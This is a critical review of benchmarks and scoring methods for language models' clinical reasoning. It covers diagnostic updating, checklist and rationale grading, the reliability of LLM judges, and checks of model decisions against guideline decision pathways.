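Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before considering enough alternatives. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that language models are prone to it. They tested 21 models on 29 standard cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, asking in turn for the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, which were among the best of 2025 but have since been surpassed.

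Models usually got the final diagnosis right, but they often failed more than 80% of questions about the possible diagnoses. Much of this failure rate comes from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence of premature closure than it seems. A model had to select every correct option from a list and no incorrect ones. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time gets the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). Average accuracy shows a much smaller gap. For Claude 4.5 Opus, it was only 5 points lower on possible diagnoses than on which tests to order.

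A model could also fail these questions by selecting too many diagnoses, which is the opposite of premature closure. Rao and colleagues did not have clinicians answer the same questions, and left optional reasoning settings off. Their results do show that models are worse at listing alternatives than at naming the final answer. To test for premature closure, researchers would need to wait until a model ranks one diagnosis first, add strong evidence against it, and see whether the model changes its ranking.

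*ER-Reason* comes closer to this because the model sees its own previous ranking at each new step. Nearly all the cases had at least three steps, so accuracy can be compared over the same patients. Accuracy fell between the first step and the third for all eight models, from 73.7% to 70.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 68.0% to 54.4% for Phi-4. Mehandru and colleagues think early errors carry forward. That is plausible, but the later findings may also have been more misleading. Hiding the previous ranking from the model would help separate these explanations.

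Another check is to change the order of the findings. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should lead to the same final probability in any order. In 2024, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that rearranging the same history, examination and test results changed how often models derived from Llama 2 correctly diagnosed real hospital cases of abdominal disease. Those models are several generations old, and the result may not apply to current ones. *ER-Reason* doesn't repeat the experiment because it presents each case in a fixed order, but researchers could use its cases to do so by shuffling the findings.

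### Where models outperform doctors

The best-known result in models' favour comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the version of their study that appeared in *Science*. They took 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department and asked OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians for up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table gives the percentage of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close:

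| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

o1 did best at every stage, and its lead was largest when there was least information. But the physicians gained more as information arrived. Between the first stage and the last, their scores rose by 23.6 and 19.7 points, compared with 14.5 for o1. They had more room to improve, so this doesn't prove that they were better at updating. It does suggest that o1's advantage came mainly from a better first guess.

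The later stages are also an imperfect test of updating because the notes contained the treating doctors' assessments, and both o1 and the physicians could improve by reading them.

Brodeur and colleagues report even larger leads elsewhere. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. For most of these comparisons, the physicians' scores came from earlier studies. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd objects that different people graded the model and the doctors, which could inflate the gap. The concern is fair, although the blogger is wrong that the cases also differed. Stricter grading could hardly explain a 55-point gap by itself.

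Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with limited information and gathers more by asking questions and ordering tests. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as simulating a panel of clinical experts. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

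This is better evidence that a system updates well than success on a complete case description, because a system that misread early findings would often order the wrong tests. However, the doctors in the study were generalists, and hospitals would normally involve specialists in such hard cases. The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, was also a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes, and that a hospital study is planned.

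### Can a correct diagnosis hide poor updating?

A model can reach the right diagnosis despite poor earlier estimates, partly because the last piece of evidence is often so strong that those estimates hardly matter. Suppose a biopsy result has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for cancer. A model that put the chance of cancer at 5% beforehand should raise it to about 98%, and a model that wrongly put it at 30% should raise it to 99.8%. Both would reach the right diagnosis, so a test of final diagnoses would score them equally. But the second model might have recommended an unnecessary operation before the biopsy. The practitioners who would have given antibiotics after a negative X-ray show how a bad estimate can affect care before the final diagnosis is known.

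Mehandru and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reaches the correct diagnosis after several updates that differ from the physicians'. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians (2025)* also hints that final accuracy is a rough measure of how models use evidence. The researchers removed normal findings that a physician had specifically asked about. Such findings should often help rule out a disease, but removing them reduced the accuracy of the models' first-choice diagnosis by only about 2–3% on average. The models may have made little use of these findings, or the rest of the case may have been enough to reach the diagnosis.

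A model can also make the right diagnosis without collecting much evidence. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, tested this on 2,500 simulated consultations drawn from published reports of rare diseases. They trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to interview the patient, order tests and consult specialists, and rewarded it more for a correct diagnosis if it had also obtained specialists' reports. They then counted correct diagnoses in two ways:

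| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis with at least half of the available test findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% |
| TrustMed-RL | 37.1% | 32.5% |

GPT-4o made about a third of its correct diagnoses, and GPT-5 about a fifth, without half of the findings. Some may reflect efficiency, since a good doctor doesn't order every test. Others may be lucky guesses, or the model may have recognized a published case. The trained model relied less on incomplete evidence, but GPT-5 was considerably more accurate.

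Two senior physicians then reviewed 200 of the trained model's consultations in which the automatic scoring had accepted the diagnosis. They gave at least 4 out of 5 to 83% of the consultations for grounding conclusions in evidence, 79% for interpreting findings, and 72% for using evidence and revising the diagnosis. So even when the diagnosis was accepted, the physicians saw a weakness in how the model used evidence or revised its diagnosis in more than a quarter of consultations. Only 67% scored at least 4 on all three measures.

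Zhan and colleagues take these ratings as a sign that the model's consultations are "aligned with human diagnostic reasoning". That is generous, because a third of even the successful consultations fell short on at least one measure. Revision seems to be the model's main remaining weakness, though the gap between 72% and 79% is only 14 consultations, and the lowest score also covers the use of evidence. The physicians reviewed no consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis. Adding some, without telling the physicians which diagnoses were correct, would show whether the model revises its views better when it gets the diagnosis right.

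## How is written reasoning scored against that of clinicians?

The physicians who reviewed TrustMed-RL's consultations gave each one a few overall ratings. Such reviews are slow, and two physicians may look for different things, so many researchers set a more detailed procedure in advance. The grader scores only the reasoning that the model states, and can compare it with an expert's written rationale for the same case, check it against a list of required points, or rate it on a scale that medical educators use for trainees' notes.

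### One answer, three scores

Suppose again that the invented patient with diabetes started an ACE inhibitor, in this case ramipril, a month before the cough began. A doctor asks a model what is causing the cough, and it responds:

"This patient with type 2 diabetes has a persistent dry cough. It began a month after they started ramipril, and drugs of this type often cause a cough, so ramipril is the most likely cause. Lung cancer is less likely. Replace ramipril with losartan and see whether the cough clears up. Continue metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes."

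Most of this is sensible, but the last sentence is dangerous. The patient's doctor stopped metformin in June because of the low kidney result. The response also leaves out the chest CT, which should still go ahead.

An expert's rationale for the same question might have four steps: the cough began soon after the patient started ramipril, ACE inhibitors often cause a cough, the CT should go ahead in case of cancer, and another drug should replace ramipril. The response contains three of the four, so it scores 75%. The metformin error does not lower the score, because the expert had no reason to mention metformin in a rationale about a cough.

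A checklist can include things the model should avoid, and can give more weight to important points:

| Point | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Links the cough to ramipril | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends replacing ramipril | 4 | Yes |
| Says the chest CT should go ahead | 5 | No |
| Does not recommend metformin | 5 | No |
| Uses fewer than 100 words | 1 | Yes |

The response earns 10 of 20 points, or 50%. It would have earned 10 of 15, or 67%, if the checklist's author hadn't anticipated the metformin error.

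The best-known graded scale is Revised-IDEA, which Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, designed for the admission notes of doctors in training. A rater might score the response like this:

| Part of the scale | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: risk factors, main complaint, time course, precise medical description | 4 | 3 (no risk factors, such as smoking) |
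| Several possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood | 2 | 2 |
| Findings that support the leading diagnosis | 2 | 1 (the timing) |
| Findings that bear on an alternative diagnosis | 2 | 0 |

The total is 6 out of 10, the minimum that Schaye and colleagues call "high-quality" reasoning. The scale has no item for a dangerous recommendation.

### Comparison with a reference rationale

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built a benchmark called MedR-Bench from 1,453 published case reports, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment. GPT-4o reorganised each report into a patient summary, a set of reasoning steps taken from the discussion section, and the final diagnosis or treatment. It also serves as the judge. It splits a model's reasoning into steps and calculates three scores:

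efficiency = steps that add something new / all steps

factuality = correct steps / steps that add something new

completeness = reference steps found in the response / all reference steps

If each sentence of the invented response counts as one step, the first of the five steps merely restates the record, so efficiency is 4/5, or 80%. To score factuality, the judge searches the web for each remaining step and decides whether the results support it. In Qiu and colleagues' formula, this decision depends on the step and the search results, not on the patient's record. Search results would support the statement that metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, so the response could score 100% for factuality. This is a serious weakness for testing reasoning over a patient's trajectory, because a statement that is true in general can be wrong for the patient.

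Qiu and colleagues tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Baichuan-M1-14B, all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The models' reasoning steps were mostly accurate, with factuality often above 95%, but they usually covered only 70–80% of the reference steps, a measure called completeness. When the models had all the test results and only had to make a diagnosis, Gemini scored highest on both factuality (98.2%) and completeness (83.3%). QwQ had the lowest efficiency (71.2%) and a factuality of only 84.0%, but its long, repetitive reasoning still covered 80.0% of the reference steps, so completeness depends partly on how much a model writes.

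Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models frequently omit critical steps. Here, a step is critical if the doctors who published the case wrote it down. But those doctors were writing to teach readers, after they knew the diagnosis, and a competent clinician might skip some of the steps as obvious. GPT-4o's completeness judgements are also the least reliable of the three types. Human evaluators checked 100 cases for each type and found that GPT-4o was right 98% of the time on efficiency, 99% on factuality and 90% on completeness. If all the completeness errors were steps that GPT-4o had overlooked in the models' reasoning, the models' true completeness could be about ten points higher.

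For *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) wrote new rationales instead of taking them from publications. Their MedThink-Bench has 500 difficult questions from public datasets, covering ten areas from pathology to ethics. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, checks whether the tested model's rationale supports each expert step. The score is the share of expert steps that are supported.

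Medical experts also scored the rationales by hand, which shows how much the judge depends on the reference:

| | Correlation with experts' scores | Range of average scores for 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 45–76% |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.68–0.87 | 48–77% |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.01–0.27 | 82–91% |

Without the expert steps, the judge approved nearly everything, and its scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. The judge took about 52 minutes with those steps to do work that took the experts nearly 62 hours. Older measures that count shared words or compare meanings automatically also did poorly, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.45.

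Jiang and colleagues point out in their review that a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement. A judge that scored every rationale 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also counted individual errors. About 15% of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong by the experts' standard, and it missed about 16% of what the experts had accepted. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and then rejected. Such an error would be particularly misleading in a test of belief updating, where the aim is to see which ideas the model gives up.

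MedThink-Bench also ranked models differently by reasoning than by accuracy. MedGemma-27B got the highest reasoning score from the experts but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score and answered 69.2% correctly. All twelve models tested are well behind those of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that accuracy misses the quality of the reasoning. That is partly true, but the reasoning score counts the required steps and subtracts nothing for false ones, so a model can get most of the points and still reach a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem in long expert-level answers across several fields. Models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

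### Checklists with weighted points

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) applies the checklist approach to five hard scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. A clinician drafted an ideal answer for each scenario, and the five answers were turned into a total of 184 yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion is weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) by its clinical impact. HealthBench, a much larger test built on health conversations, also uses weighted criteria written by physicians.

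Ismail and colleagues tested three of the best models of early to mid-2026, which newer ones have since overtaken. The table gives the percentage of criteria that each model met, leaving out the single criterion with a weight of 2:

| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
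| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 41.7 |

The models met only 32.4–41.7% of the critical criteria, and all three missed the same 55 of the 108. One of these misses was a failure to reason over time. A patient was admitted with heart failure, and their BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, later fell from 1,240 to 680. This was evidence that the patient no longer had too much fluid, but all three models kept to the initial assessment.

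The table doesn't really support Ismail and colleagues' description of the results as an "inversion of clinical priority", meaning that models do worst on what matters most. Success rates hardly change between weights 3 and 5, and Gemini did slightly better on critical criteria than on those with weights of 3 or 4. The contrast is between these criteria and ten trivial ones. It is safer to conclude that the models were much better at following instructions and formatting their answers than at clinical content.

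The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if the three models averaged less than 60% on it. One scenario, about a woman with twins, asthma and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without that scenario, the share of critical criteria that every model missed falls from 51% to 31% (22 of 70). No clinicians answered the scenarios under the same conditions, so there is no human score to compare with.

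The quality of a checklist depends on its items. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, clinicians reviewed 71 criteria intended to penalise unsafe behaviour and kept only 27 as relevant. For the safety flag in Jiang and colleagues' proposed rubric, each case's writer lists the serious hazards and any time limits before seeing the models' responses. If a response is not flagged, that means only that the grader found none of the listed errors.

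### Graded scales from medical education

The original IDEA scale has the same four parts as Revised-IDEA: an interpretive summary, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and alternatives. It gives raters few descriptions of what each score means, and they often disagree. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between notes rather than between raters. According to Jiang and colleagues' review, the correlation was 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. These values are good enough for giving students feedback but not for high-stakes decisions.

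Schaye and colleagues revised the scale by adding specific descriptions for each score. Three physicians then used it to rate 50 notes and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74–0.90). Members of the same team had reached 0.55 with the original scale. The improvement is plausible but hard to measure, because the earlier figure comes from only 15 notes and its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.84. The raters had also helped develop the revised scale and had discussed their disagreements in three rounds, so outside raters might agree less closely.

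Only 134 of 252 clinicians' notes (53%) scored at least 6 on Revised-IDEA, and the average for explaining alternative diagnoses was 0.49 out of 2. Many doctors in training leave out their reasons for rejecting an alternative, so a model that does the same is similar to them in this respect.

For patient trajectories, though, the scale has two large gaps. The time course of the illness is worth at most one point out of ten, and any mention of it earns that point. The raters also did not have the patients' full records, so they judged only whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. Schaye and colleagues expect a supervising doctor to check both. According to Jiang and colleagues, nobody has yet established how reliable the scale is for text from language models.

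Some researchers have written new scales for scoring models' reasoning. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four kidney specialists scored nine steps of reasoning on nine cases, without knowing which model had written the reasoning. Each step got 0 for incorrect, 1 for "reasonable but suboptimal" or 2 for correct. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025 and no longer among the best.

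### How reliable are LLM judges?

Most of these procedures are affordable only when a language model does the grading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 LLM judges using about 541,000 judgements. The newest judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were from spring 2026. None of the three datasets was clinical, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning.

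On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses with human preferences, every judge's raw agreement with humans was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with the human raters 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues blame chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because a judge can choose either response or a tie. But with chance agreement of one-third, 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77:

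(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

Ties probably explain much of the rest of the gap. The raw figure excludes pairs that the human raters called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Subtracting 33 to 41 points from any other study's figure would therefore be a mistake.

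Ismail and colleagues' study shows how much the correction for chance can vary. Three LLM judges agreed with the clinicians on 92.8–94.6% of 552 verdicts, but the researchers did not calculate kappa. The clinicians marked 211 verdicts (38%) as "met". If the judges did so about equally often, chance agreement would be about 53% and kappa would be 0.85–0.89, which is very good. But whenever at least two of the three judges disagreed with a clinician, the clinician reviewed the verdict and could change it. If the researchers measured agreement after this review, the figures are too high.

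The choice of judge also makes a big difference. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The judges used in MedR-Bench and MedThink-Bench were near the bottom, with 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini. These low scores don't invalidate the medical results, because matching a rationale to an expert's steps is easier than the JudgeBench task of working out which of two answers is correct, but a stronger judge might change them. When Zhou and colleagues tried different judges on the same rationales from Llama-3.3-70B, larger models gave average scores of 52–55%, while Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave 70–89%.

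Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues measured it by showing judges each pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of 50%, but GPT-5.4 still favoured one position 58% of the time.

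Swapping the order of two responses shows whether a judge favours one because of its position, so GPT-5 judged TrajOnco's reasoning in both orders. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again (a reliability of 0.992) because it made the same biased choice each time. Position bias doesn't arise when a judge marks one response against a checklist, but the judge can still be too lenient or miss a point in unfamiliar wording.

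Researchers can also test a judge by planting errors in the reasoning it scores. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning and swapped its steps, changed numbers, removed key points or inserted irrelevant material, then measured how far each error lowered the score. This is an evidence edit applied to the judge's input. For patient trajectories, a useful version would swap two dates or restore a stopped drug, since a judge that gives the same score afterwards can't be checking the timeline.

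Clinicians also disagree with each other, so their ratings are an imperfect standard for LLM judges. Ismail and colleagues cite MedHELM, a broad set of medical tests, in which a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between the clinicians themselves.

### When a different line of reasoning is also valid

Suppose a second model agrees that ramipril probably caused the invented patient's cough, explains why, and says the chest CT should go ahead. But it advises continuing ramipril until the CT result arrives, because the cough is mild and the drug may help protect the patient's kidneys. Many doctors would accept this plan. The response contains three of the four steps in the expert's rationale, so it scores 75%, the same as the response that recommended metformin.

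A reference rationale usually records only one acceptable route, and a grader counts departures from it as omissions. A different choice early on can also lose a model several points. For example, a checklist that assumes a certain drug may include separate items for its dose, monitoring and side effects, and a model that sensibly chooses another drug will miss them all.

This may have affected the pre-eclampsia scenario, where the models scored only 7–12%. One critical criterion was that labetalol, a blood pressure drug, is a relative contraindication in asthma, so doctors should weigh its benefits against the risk of narrowing the airways. The models ruled the drug out. As evidence that doctors weigh these risks, Ismail and colleagues cite a finding that 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol intravenously during their hospital stay for delivery. But more than 80% did not,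 although some may not have needed such treatment. The models' answer was less complete than the ideal, but avoiding the drug could still be safe if they offered a suitable alternative.

Exam questions create the same difficulty. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) had a clinician review the seven questions out of 100 that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. In one, the model correctly diagnosed porphyria cutanea tarda, a skin disease, but chose low-dose hydroxychloroquine because the patient's iron stores were normal. The official answer was to remove blood. The paper calls hydroxychloroquine an "alternative first line treatment", so the model's reasoning was largely defensible. In another case, about a blocked artery in a leg, the model chose the right operation but skipped the urgent blood thinner that should come first. Both answers count as equally wrong. The clinician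 did not review the 93 correct answers in the same way, so the study can't show how often a right answer rested on bad reasoning.

The simplest improvement is to write down several acceptable answers before testing. Under Jiang and colleagues' rubric, the case writer lists acceptable alternative actions, and in their review they suggest dividing checklist items into required, optional and prohibited ones. For the invented patient, "CT goes ahead" would be required, "replace ramipril now" would be optional and "continue metformin" would be prohibited. The response that recommends waiting for the CT would then get full marks for its plan, and the one that recommends metformin would fail.

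Another option is to penalise mistakes by how dangerous they are. *GAPS* (2025) has four levels for unwanted content: irrelevant statements, errors that don't affect the final advice, inferior but plausible treatments, and dangerous recommendations. A model that picks a second-choice drug loses fewer points than one that recommends an overdose. The kidney specialists' middle score, "reasonable but suboptimal", has a similar purpose, but neither approach helps when an unexpected plan is as good as the reference.

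Zhou and colleagues compare each expert step with the model's whole rationale, so a model can present its steps in another order or combine several into one. This doesn't help a model that takes a different clinical route. For treatment plans, Qiu and colleagues also have their judge search the web, because the same disease can have several accepted treatments. Even so, no model scored above 31% on the plans, although most scored above 95% on the factuality of their reasoning. Bad plans surely explain some of that gap, but the judge may also have failed to recognise some good ones.

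*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids free-text grading in its benchmark, MR-Bench, on the grounds that scores from LLM judges depend on which judge is used. Models instead choose from fixed options drawn from real health records, with plausible wrong answers. This makes scoring consistent, but a model can't propose a valid plan that isn't on the list, and the score doesn't show how the model reached its choice.

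Someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge unexpected answers. Ismail and colleagues had a second clinician review each checklist before use, and the clinicians' verdicts were final when the LLM judges disagreed with them. But those disagreements were only about whether a response met a criterion, so they didn't test whether the criterion was fair. If every judge correctly marks that a response didn't recommend labetalol, there is no disagreement, and nobody checks whether the alternative was just as good. A better check would be to send a sample of low-scoring responses to clinicians who haven't seen the reference answer and ask whether they would accept the plan.

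## Can a model's decisions be checked against clinical guidelines?

A clinical guideline sets out what to do for a whole class of patients, whereas clinicians have to write a new checklist for every case. If researchers turn a guideline into explicit rules, a program can compare a model's decisions with those rules step by step. Several teams did this on a large scale in 2026 and found that models often depart from guidelines, although a departure isn't always a mistake. Guidelines also represent only medical knowledge, which is one of three standards for clinical logic. The other two are usual practice and patient benefit.

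### A pathway for one nodule

A decision pathway consists of conditions to check, branches that depend on the answers, and actions, some with time limits. A simplified pathway for a solid 6 mm lung nodule, following the British Thoracic Society's guideline, might read:

1. Repeat the CT scan after three months.
2. If the volume doubling time is under 400 days, investigate further. Otherwise, scan again one year after the first scan.
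3. At one year, recalculate the doubling time. If it is under 400 days, investigate further. Otherwise, follow the guideline's advice for slower growth.

Suppose a patient's scan on 6 January 2025 shows a 6 mm nodule. The nodule still measures 6 mm on 14 April, but it measures 8 mm on 12 January 2026. Even measured from the first scan, its doubling time is only about 298 days, so the pathway leads to further investigation.

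If a model recommends another scan in a year instead, a checker can report that it took the wrong branch at step 3. A model that never recommended the three-month scan omitted an action, and one that recommended it after nine months chose the right action too late. The patient's own second scan was eight days late, which a sensible doctor would not count as a deviation, so someone has to choose an allowed window around each deadline for the checker to use.

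### MEGA-CDP: 42,353 pathways

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEGA-CDP, the largest test of this kind, built from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. GPT-5.2 turned each guideline into a tree of yes-or-no questions, and each route from the top of a tree to a conclusion became a pathway. The test has 42,353 pathways, with a median of six questions each. GPT-5.2 then wrote a patient case to fit each pathway. In a check of material from 500 guidelines, fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and 1% of the cases had problems.

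The tested model receives the guideline in both versions of the test, so it doesn't need to have memorized it. In one version, it also receives the whole case and writes out its steps and conclusion. In the other, it has to question a simulated patient, who answers only "yes" or "no".

GPT-5.4 Mini, the judge, rates how well each of the model's steps matches each reference step. The ratings are converted to distances from 0 (same decision) to 1 (unrelated), and a program finds the alignment of the two sequences with the lowest total distance, without changing the order of either:

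pathway cost = total distance along the best alignment / number of matched pairs

Suppose the reference has three questions in this order: whether a nodule is solid, whether it is at least 6 mm, and whether its doubling time is under 400 days. Suppose also that matching steps have a distance of 0 and all others 0.75. Leaving out the size question gives a penalty of (0 + 0.75 + 0) / 3, or 25%. Keeping all three questions but putting size before solidity gives a penalty of at least 37.5%. The measure therefore penalises a harmless swap more than an omission. Some of the reference order is also arbitrary, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to split criteria that apply together into successive questions.

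Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 7,458 cases. These are some of the results, in percent (lower is better for cost):

| Model | Cost, whole case | Correct conclusion, whole case | Cost, questioning | Correct conclusion, questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.2 | 75.8 | 63.7 | 26.6 |
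| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 42.4 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 28.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 46.6 | 57.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.4 followed the pathways most closely but reached fewer correct conclusions than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3-235B. Its lead in following the pathways may partly reflect a similar writing style, since a model from the same family wrote the reference steps. GPT-5.4 still led when Chen and colleagues changed the judge, but its resemblance to the reference could still explain part of the lead. All of these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

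The paper uses a single case to show where models depart from the pathway. When questioning the patient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out steps, skipped ahead, asked unnecessary questions and reversed the order, but still reached the right conclusion. The paper does not report how common each error was.

The much worse results for questioning may also reflect the test's design, not just poor reasoning. Each case contains only the facts on its own pathway. If a model asks about anything else, the simulated patient has instructions to make up a plausible answer, which could send the model down a different branch from the reference. Some models also failed to complete the dialogue in the required format, including GPT-5.4 in about a quarter of cases.

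Two human annotators agreed with the cost measure on 90% of 200 pairs of pathways, as often as they agreed with each other. They judged which pathway in each pair was closer to the reference and did not assess which was better medical care.

Models can also fail after reading the patient's facts correctly. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the facts and ordinary software follow the decision branches. Compared with letting the model do everything, this raised agreement with the reference conclusion on the MEGA-CDP benchmark from 83.2% to 96.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 74.3% to 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are small, and stronger ones may gain less. On MedGUIDE, another benchmark, where the rules often leave several options open, this approach hardly improved on the best alternative.

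### Recognising a guideline and applying it

Doctors and patients often won't supply the relevant guideline when they ask a model a question. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents CPGBench, which tests how models respond without it. The researchers extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, issued in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations, and had DeepSeek-R1 write a conversation around each recommendation.

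For the detection test, a model reads the full conversation and has to identify the recommendation and the title of its source. For the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the simulated clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. GPT-4o judges whether that reply contains the recommendation. Four of the eight models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Recommendation detected | Source named | Recommendation applied |
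|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B, Baichuan-M2-32B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B also applied recommendations much less often than they detected them. On the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, every model detected a larger share than it did overall but applied a slightly smaller one. GPT-5 applied the most of these, at 61.3%. It dates from 2025 and is much less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

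Tan and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing guidelines and using them. I think that goes too far, because the detection test shows the model the recommendation. Picking it out is mostly reading comprehension, and a model could do it without already knowing the guideline. The adherence test requires one particular recommendation in the next reply, so a model fails if it sensibly asks about allergies first or gives different but sound advice.

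GPT-4o's all-or-nothing scoring also had no category for partial adherence. Human raters judged about 44% of the sampled replies partly adherent, and the reported kappa of 0.70 between GPT-4o and the raters excludes those replies.

A newer study suggests that recent models apply a guideline well when they are given the relevant part of it. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,200 scenarios generated from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, gave a fully acceptable answer 83.1% of the time from memory and 96.2% of the time with the right excerpt. Models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis, mainly because they left out tests, safety checks or later steps. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the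 answers, which may have favoured the Gemini models being tested.

### Checking a whole course of care

Hospitals have checked whole courses of care against guidelines for years, though clinicians rather than AI provided that care. In this method, called conformance checking, software compares the dated events in a patient's record with a formal version of the guideline. *Process Mining and Conformance Checking of Long Running Processes* applied it to 1,023 melanoma patients in Vienna, who have repeated follow-up visits at set intervals. The researchers divided time into periods so that existing software could check the intervals between visits as well as their order.

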